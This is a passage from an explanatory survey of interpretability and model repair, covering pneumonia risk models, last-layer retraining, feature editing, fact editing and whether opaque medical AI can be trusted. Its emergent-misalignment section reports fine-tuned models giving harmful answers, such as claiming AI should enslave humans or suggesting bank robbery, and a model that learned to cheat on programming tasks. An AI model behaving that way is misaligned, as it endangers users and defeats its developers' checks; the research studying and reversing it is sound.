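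This is a large improvement, and the researchers achieved it without learning why the model invents page elements. When they looked for the parts responsible, the best combination of adjustments to attention heads and layers corrected only 8.9 per cent of these errors. Amplifying a single layer made the model produce invalid actions, but these were garbled text, unlike the plausible search boxes it invents by itself. Sparse autoencoders found no clearly relevant features either.

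Swapping values between runs, which worked for prices, is difficult here because no two runs are alike. The researchers tried to create matching pairs by deleting the model's chosen action from the list. The model then invented an action only 38 per cent of the time, and the two runs took different paths through the site afterwards. The source of valid choices also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same element and could recover it from the record of its earlier actions when the researchers scrambled the list.

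When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list from a structured data format to a plain numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The lira sign had similarly disabled the probe for prices.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find fragile reasoning in models. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They have access to the model's internal values and must predict whether it will still solve most of the changed versions. The organisers planned to use 180 problems and at least eight models, and to keep 30 of the problems secret for the final test.

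In the organisers' own trials on one model, a probe was right in 58.37 per cent of cases (±7.5), barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned did better, at 69.23 per cent (±10.13). Neither method was given an algorithm to look for, and a single algorithm could hardly cover so many different problems.

### Interpretations checked only on familiar data

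An interpretation can be underspecified in the same way as a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the translation masculine and is active whenever the text mentions a doctor. They could interpret this as a bias, with the program inferring a person's sex from their profession, but the neuron could equally well be responding to men, which would be correct.

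Both interpretations fit every case in the data, and switching off the neuron in those cases would not distinguish them, because it removes the masculine form either way. More data of the same kind would not help, as with the thermometers in the unheated warehouse. To tell the interpretations apart, the researchers would need a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse.

The problem also occurs in real models. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified in a model's chats but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. In the bracket experiment, a quarter of the heads whose preference depended on the end of the string consistently favoured violations on the new strings, although heads of their type should have favoured the other positions. A description of those heads that was correct for familiar strings would have been wrong for the new ones.

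Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state interpretations that a test could refute, test them again under other conditions, and use them to predict failures nobody has yet observed. The price experiment partly meets this standard, because the researchers used dollar questions to locate the variables and then predicted errors on lira questions.

An interpretation of one model may also not hold for another. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. They cite evidence that the broad mechanisms are often the same at other stages of training and in models of other sizes. But some findings change with the random seed, so a developer who retrains a model may have to repeat the analysis before relying on it.

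## Correcting errors whose mechanism is known

Some corrections to a model's errors require detailed knowledge of the model's mechanism, while others need only a description of the error or a few hundred better examples.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a problem emerged in a less accurate system with readable rules, which had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

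The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it without looking inside a network, such as retraining without asthma patients or dropping asthma from the inputs. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight from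 negative to zero or positive.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on data from the same study. It predicts the probability of death *p* by adding up separate terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ⱼₖ does the same for a pair of inputs. The model has 46 inputs and 10 pairs, so a doctor can inspect all of it as 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.86, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.85.

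One of the graphs showed that asthma lowered the risk. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death, and the asthma term is −0.5. The model then predicts a 6.3 per cent risk. Deleting the asthma graph returns the prediction to 10 per cent, and redrawing it at +0.5 raises the prediction to 15.4 per cent. Neither change affects the other graphs. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

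A doctor has to choose how high to redraw the graph, because the data contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to determine it. The repair will not raise the test score, since the test patients received the same care as the training patients. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that errors of this sort give a model high test accuracy. He considered the unrepaired model good for health insurers but unsafe for decisions about treatment.

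Caruana also advised developers to keep a suspect input during training and edit its term afterwards. If they dropped asthma beforehand, related inputs such as wheezing could presumably take over part of its effect, and the error would be harder to recognise.

The other graphs revealed unexpected problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. The graph for heart rate had such an odd shape that the researchers checked the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently treated rates in that range as normal and entered them as zero.

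According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the 1990s neural network made similar mistakes about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about either condition. Anyone who knew about the asthma error could have corrected the network without a readable model. The readable model was more useful for finding the errors that remained.

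This advantage shrinks as the number of graphs grows. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 3,956 inputs to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They examined only the few of its more than 4,000 terms that mattered most for individual patients.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that it may be possible to correct an image classifier's use of the background without rebuilding the whole network, even though the classifier has no part labelled "background" that a developer could delete.

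The Waterbirds data set consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95 per cent of the training images, the background matches the bird's usual habitat. An ordinary network classified about 98 per cent of images correctly on average, but only 75 per cent for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The network had nevertheless learned to recognise the birds. In a more extreme test, the researchers trained a network on images whose backgrounds always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38 per cent, but rose to 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The internal values therefore contained the information needed to recognise the birds, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

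Suppose the last layer computes the score

$$s = w_1 \times \text{bird} + w_2 \times \text{background}$$

where "bird" is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, "background" is 1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive score means "waterbird". With weights of 1 and 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network gets it wrong. In data where half of each kind of bird appears on each background, the background predicts nothing. A last layer trained on such data would give it a weight near zero and classify the same bird correctly.

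The method has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer and leave the other layers unchanged.
3. Collect a small data set in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common.
4. Train a new last layer on it.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared this with two methods that require no knowledge of the network's internals. GroupDRO, described earlier, concentrates training on the group the model handles worst. Just Train Twice uses a first network to identify difficult cases, then gives them more weight when training a second. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

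| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | GroupDRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird: background | 74.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair: sex | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Contradictory sentences: words such as "no" | 65.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments: groups mentioned | 55.6% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as GroupDRO, which needs a group label for every training case and may require developers to train the whole network several times. Training a new last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for a very large image collection. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background helps with most images.

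This repair relies on the fact that networks have often learned the useful features but weight them badly. Developers have to know what the shortcut is and find cases in which it fails, but they don't have to identify any neurons.

The repair also depends on what the earlier layers have learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested images with a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a car or truck below. When the digit always matched the correct answer in training, they could not recover the information about the vehicle with high accuracy. They also tried to make an image classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. A new last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21 to 34 per cent, while training an entire network on images without the usual textures gave 81 per cent.

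Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to realistic medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Balanced data may not exist. In the early COVID-19 collections, for example, all the positive images came from one source, so developers had no positive images from other sources to collect or reweight. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a similar problem and solved it by editing the model's internal features.

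They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier used the internal values of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to separate the internal values into features.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
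3. Have a person look at text that activates each important feature and decide whether it should matter for the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the original, biased data.

The effect of a feature with value *f* on the loss *m* is the change in *m* when the feature becomes zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, but the gradient gives an estimate:

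$$m(f = 0) - m(f) \approx -f \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}$$

If a feature has a value of 2 and the gradient is −0.3, setting the feature to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers used a slower but more accurate estimate, which averages the gradient over several points between the feature's value and zero.

They found 67 important features and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer could be predicted from the person's gender, so 50 per cent means no dependence on gender.

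| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data, without using any such data. The person inspecting the features didn't need to suspect gender beforehand. A developer who did suspect it could have tried deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, which requires no access to the model's internals.

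The choice of which internal parts to remove mattered. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they abandoned a version of SHIFT that removed them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy in the worst group reached only 41.5 per cent. The result might be different for newer and larger models, whose neurons seem easier to interpret.

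The demonstration was small, covering two professions and a language model with 70 million parameters. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the model's internal values, so a person reading the features would miss any shortcut in that part.

Developers can avoid searching for features by building a language model that bases its predictions on named concepts. In *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), researchers removed the concept "overpriced" from such a model, which classified reviews as positive or negative. This changed 2,726 of its test predictions from negative to positive. The edit might suit a company that wants to measure product quality separately from price, but it would introduce errors for one that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied.

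### Emergent misalignment

An attempt to change one behaviour can alter many others. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that the researchers first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans.

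The researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia, it occurred in several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Nature Asia's Japanese summary reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with none for the original model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

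The team then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most on a set of 44 test questions, and steered the model with each one to see how its answers changed. Ten of these features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

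Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. A villain is more likely than other characters to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by making the model more villainous in general. Another OpenAI model, after training that rewarded insecure code, sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning, which supports this account.

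In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models almost back to its original level. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

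### Whether the reversal needed the internal finding

Weakening the toxic persona feature requires knowing which feature to weaken, but Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment by ordinary retraining. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

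A developer could have done this without looking inside the model, but the internal finding helps explain why training on good health advice can repair damage done by training on bad code. If both kinds of training act on the same persona, good examples from any field might weaken it.

On a broader set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice may therefore have suppressed the broad misalignment while leaving more of the original fault in place.

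The toxic persona feature was more useful as an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature's activity had already risen substantially when 5 per cent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored zero on the misalignment test.

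Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that reliably provoked it, and could compare the model with a version from just before a short period of fine-tuning. Developers looking for an unknown fault would usually lack these advantages.

Another approach is to prevent the unwanted change during fine-tuning. Adjusting the training schedule does not seem to be enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned in general.

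Casademunt and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed unwanted concepts inside the model during fine-tuning, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. If a list of length 1, *v*, gives the direction of a concept among the internal values *a*, the method replaces *a* with

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

For example, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *a* = (2, 1), the product *a* · *v* is 2, and *a*′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. Training can then no longer lower the loss by making the model more villainous along that direction, and must fit the examples another way. Casademunt and colleagues reported about a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers without changing the training data.

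Such a method is most useful when a company needs the narrow skill and cannot get better examples. It also depends more on the internal finding than retraining does, because if the company suppressed the wrong direction, the model could still easily become misaligned.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive assumption that a developer who wants to correct a false belief in a language model should find where the model stores it and change the weights there. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

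To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. When GPT-J has to complete a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original internal values from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

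$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the copied values bring the probability back to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. A large effect suggests that these layers carry the fact.

They changed facts with ROME, which alters the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Researchers test with false answers to be sure the model hadn't already learned them. They edited each fact at several layers and checked whether edits worked better where the tracing effect was larger.

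Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. A developer would do better to edit the same layer every time than to locate each fact first.

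Replacing a fact might have been the wrong test, so the researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model recover them from noisy input. They repeated the comparison with three other editing methods. The tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored in another layer, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose three layers add 0, 5 and 1 to the score for "Seattle", and nothing else affects the answer. The second layer contributes most of that score, but an edit to any of the three that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer to "Paris". Real layers are not interchangeable like this, because they also respond to the output of earlier layers. The researchers left the explanation open.

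The study covers short English statements and two models of at most 6 billion parameters each. Its result is also consistent with tracing being useful. Earlier tracing had shown that the model's representation of the last part of a subject's name plays a special role, and ROME works better when it targets that position.

Locating important parts of the network also did not lead to a good repair for the web agent that invented page elements. Aghzal and colleagues found that the attention heads in layer 22 differed most between valid and invented actions, but amplifying these heads and weakening three other parts of the network corrected few of the errors. Amplifying the heads in layer 27 as well corrected even fewer errors and spoiled 27.6 per cent of the valid actions.

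In the successful internal repairs, the researchers chose what to change by testing something close to the repair itself. Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of removing each feature, then removed the unwanted ones. Wang and colleagues chose the persona features by steering the model with them. Causal tracing instead measures where information can be restored, which may not be the best place to change the weights.

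### How internal repairs compare with ordinary ones

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge work on model internals by the decisions and improvements it makes possible. Aghzal and colleagues cite them for the observation that few findings about internals have yet led to concrete gains in performance. Orgad and colleagues put this a little more gently, describing a number of successes but saying that these make up a relatively small fraction of the literature.

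Part of the problem is that researchers often compare a new internal method only with other internal methods. Orgad and colleagues want them to include ordinary alternatives, such as changing a language model's instructions or fine-tuning it. They cite the AxBench benchmark, where these alternatives often controlled a model's behaviour better than internal methods did. At a 2025 workshop on practical uses of this research, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently practical.

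Some of the successes they list involve little knowledge of a mechanism. In one, a robotics team used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's output, to discard harmful demonstrations. The team achieved the best results in its field with 33 per cent of the original data. It corrected the data without having to work out how the robot's model computed its movements.

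Other examples depend more directly on mechanisms. Researchers discovered attention heads in transformers that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. Orgad and colleagues say this discovery influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model whose predecessors lacked such a mechanism. They also believe internal methods could make small, targeted corrections using fewer resources than retraining, but concede that this is not yet fully practical.

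One objection to the standard set by Orgad and colleagues is that nobody can predict which basic discoveries will become useful. They accept this and do not ask every study to produce an immediate application.

A developer's choice of repair often depends on the available data. If there are examples in which the shortcut fails, reweighting the data or training a new last layer needs few resources and usually works. If examples of the desired behaviour are easy to write, brief fine-tuning may be enough, as it was for GPT-4o. Internal repairs are most clearly better when neither kind of example is available, as with the biographies in which every nurse was a woman.

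## Whether a model must be understood to be trusted

Developers have corrected many errors without knowing how the model worked, so perhaps nobody needs to understand a model before relying on it. Some philosophers agree, and think a good track record is enough. Others think that important decisions should be made with models people can understand, or that researchers should keep trying to explain how opaque models work.

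### Relying on a good record

Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already depends on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood, but doctors had evidence that both drugs helped. Theories about mechanisms in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so London considered careful tests of accuracy a better safeguard than a plausible explanation.

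Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a similar argument in 2021 under the name computational reliabilism. They wrote that people may believe an AI system's results if the algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results" (quoted by Doboszewski and Elder). Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a network that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these predictions are very accurate. He writes that it seems fair to believe its next prediction will be right or nearly so.

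How much a record proves depends on its length. If a model fails on each case with probability *p*, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a mistake is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 3,000 in a row right. A run of 3,000 correct answers therefore makes a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 unlikely, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 remains possible. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of cases, the same record contains only about 30 tests. A model that failed on 9.5 per cent of that group would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting all 30 right.

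The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tests. A record of any length can mislead if they don't.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence for this position is a Swedish trial of breast screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other, an AI program was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and to help them spot cancers.

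| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Their rate matters more than the other figures because a program could find many slow-growing tumours and still miss the dangerous ones. Going by the rates, radiologists with AI found roughly 77 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Some of the extra cancers might have turned up at a later screening anyway, and a few might never have caused harm.

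The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they could.

Getting this result didn't require an explanation of how the program worked. Even if the program relied partly on some odd feature of the images, radiologists using it found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms. But the trial tested a procedure in which at least one radiologist was supposed to read every mammogram, so it doesn't show how the program would perform alone.

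It also contains little information about outliers. The higher detection rate held across age groups and levels of breast density, but these are large categories. A group that made up 1 per cent of the participants would have had about 530 women in the AI half of the trial and, at the overall rate, about four cancers. If the program had missed those cancers, the averages would hardly have changed.

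### Other scanners and later years

A clinic that wants to rely on the Swedish result has to decide whether its own patients, scanners and software are similar enough. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, which gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, and the clinic may have a different version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45 per cent. This update looks like an improvement, but a clinic can't assume that every update will be.

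Two studies show how other programs can perform when the images change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google program on mammograms of 115,973 British women from 2015–2016. The program identified 54.1 per cent of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first radiologist to read each image.

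The team then ran the program at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. At one of the two screening services, it would have called back 11.3 per cent of women for further tests, while the first radiologist called back 3.8 per cent. At the other, the figures were 12.3 and 5.3 per cent. The program still ranked the images about as well as before, but the researchers had used the older images to choose the score that triggered a recall. After about two weeks they raised this threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

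This partly supports the reliability view, because the team noticed and reduced the problem by counting recalls, without needing to know how the program worked. Yet a record of more than 100,000 cases had not predicted how often the program would raise an alarm seven years later. Excess recalls are easy to notice within two weeks, but a missed cancer may not come to light for years. The London test included only 73 cancers found at screening.

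A change of scanner can also make a program miss cancers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With the same threshold for all scanners, the program flagged 90.5 per cent of cancers on images from a Siemens scanner, 90.5 per cent on those from a GE scanner and 65.7 per cent on those from a Philips scanner. Radiologists had found 94.3 per cent of the cancers on the Philips images at the original screening. An executive at the company that makes the program said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners.

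A lower threshold for the Philips scanner raised the share to 77.1 per cent. These percentages are imprecise, since only 35 women with cancer had been scanned on that scanner, but the program's scores for all Philips images were clearly lower than for images from other scanners. Blum and colleagues conclude that clinics may need a separate threshold for each device and may have to stop using the AI on some of them.

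Clinics cannot easily avoid such differences by buying the same scanner. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output of Artificial Intelligence Software* covers 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme. It found that image-processing software, settings and radiation doses varied between machines. The audit did not measure how this variation affected any AI program.

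### When an opaque method has a check

Doboszewski and Elder defend the reliability view for astronomy, but with conditions. Developers should train an opaque model on a wide range of physically reasonable cases and keep track of any bias their choices introduce. Astronomers also need an independent way to check the results, such as expert judgement or a different method of analysis. Where these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the model interpretable. Without independent evidence, they would not trust a claimed discovery that rests mainly on machine learning.

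One example of the risk is a network that estimates how much matter the universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy. Researchers trained it on simulated galaxies, and its estimates were accurate to within about 10 per cent. But a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa.

The researchers discovered the failure through an outside test, but because the network is opaque, they could not easily find out what it had learned or why it failed. If they knew that it relied on, say, a quirk in how IllustrisTNG forms stars, they could predict which other simulations it would fail on. Without that knowledge, they would have to test it on each one. They also cannot test the method on another real universe before applying it to ours.

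### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin thinks developers can usually avoid this problem by not using an opaque model. She calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of previous arrests.

Part of her argument comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included repair notes and records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, noticing faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and then trying again. In the end, the most accurate models were simple.

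A readable model also makes it easier to add information that the model lacks. COMPAS, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. If the model were a published list of rules, they could see the omission.

Peterson, McGrath and Cavanaugh (2024), in *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box Counterparts?*, tested the claim about accuracy on 110 data sets. Their readable method, the sparsity-ranked lasso, is a linear model that may also use squares of inputs and products of two inputs. It chooses the weights β that minimise

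$$\lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j|$$

The first term is the total squared error, with *y* for the correct answers and *X* for the inputs, squares and products. The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, so those terms drop out of the formula. The penalty *w*ⱼ is higher for products and squares, which therefore stay in the formula only if the data strongly support them. (For yes-or-no answers, the method replaces the squared error with a loss based on probabilities.)

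The table compares the method with some opaque ones on test data. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that a model accounts for.

| | Readable method | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical answers: average R² | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Numerical answers: within 5% of the best method | 62% | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| Yes-or-no answers: average AUC | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
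| Yes-or-no answers: within 5% of the best method | 79% | 70% | 71% | 56% |

On average, the readable method was about as accurate as the forests and boosted trees, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Peterson and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 71 medical studies, in which logistic regression performed as well on average as opaque methods.

Some large failures are not visible in the averages. In one data set, each case has ten yes-or-no inputs, and the answer depends on whether the number of "yes" values among five of them is even. The readable method did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50, while the forest reached 0.97 and the neural network 0.99. The rule is easy to state, but it cannot be written as a sum of terms that each use only one or two inputs. The researchers worked it out only after using the forest to identify the five inputs that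 mattered.

Another failure came from a software setting. On data about sleep apnoea, the readable method had an R² of 0.38 and the forest 0.96. By default, the software discarded all products of inputs before training. When the researchers changed this setting, the readable method's R² rose to 0.91 on a somewhat different test.

The benchmark supports Rudin within the area she had in mind. It included only data sets with fewer than 10,000 cases and at most 50 inputs, averaging 856 cases and ten inputs. The researchers did little tuning of the opaque methods and say that newer ones would probably do better. Similar accuracy on a random test set also does not mean that a readable model predicts unfamiliar cases better, since one-feature linear models extrapolated no better overall than black boxes.

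None of the data sets required a model to interpret an X-ray or hold a conversation. In a table of patient records, somebody has already chosen meaningful inputs to describe each patient. A language model has to extract meaningful features from raw text itself, and nobody has a short list of rules that does this comparably well. Rudin believes that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She wrote in 2019 that she had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but her examples came from courts, hospitals, power grids and lending.

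### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

A readable model prevents errors only if its readers notice them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw only the predictions.

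Participants who saw a simple model's calculation were better at working out what it would predict. But they were no better at following its advice when the advice was good, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, since people busy with the model's weights may pay less attention to an unusual apartment.

This counts against the idea that a doctor or judge who sees a model's formula will catch its errors case by case, but it counts less against readable models as a tool for developers. The doctors who could find the asthma error in a pneumonia model had time, medical knowledge and a graph covering all patients, whereas the participants judged apartments one at a time. A hospital might do best to have specialists read the whole model beforehand and to warn its doctors separately about unusual patients.

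### A defence of approximate explanations

If a hospital needs an opaque model, it can add post hoc explanations. Rudin objects that these explanations must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a readable version of the model, and the hospital could use that instead. One that matches it in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

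An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers but misdescribe how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that used only those two could have produced the same pattern, and COMPAS may not use race at all.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argue that approximations can be useful. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who looked for lung lesions with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also had maps of the influential pixels. The maps made them more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule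 it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed.

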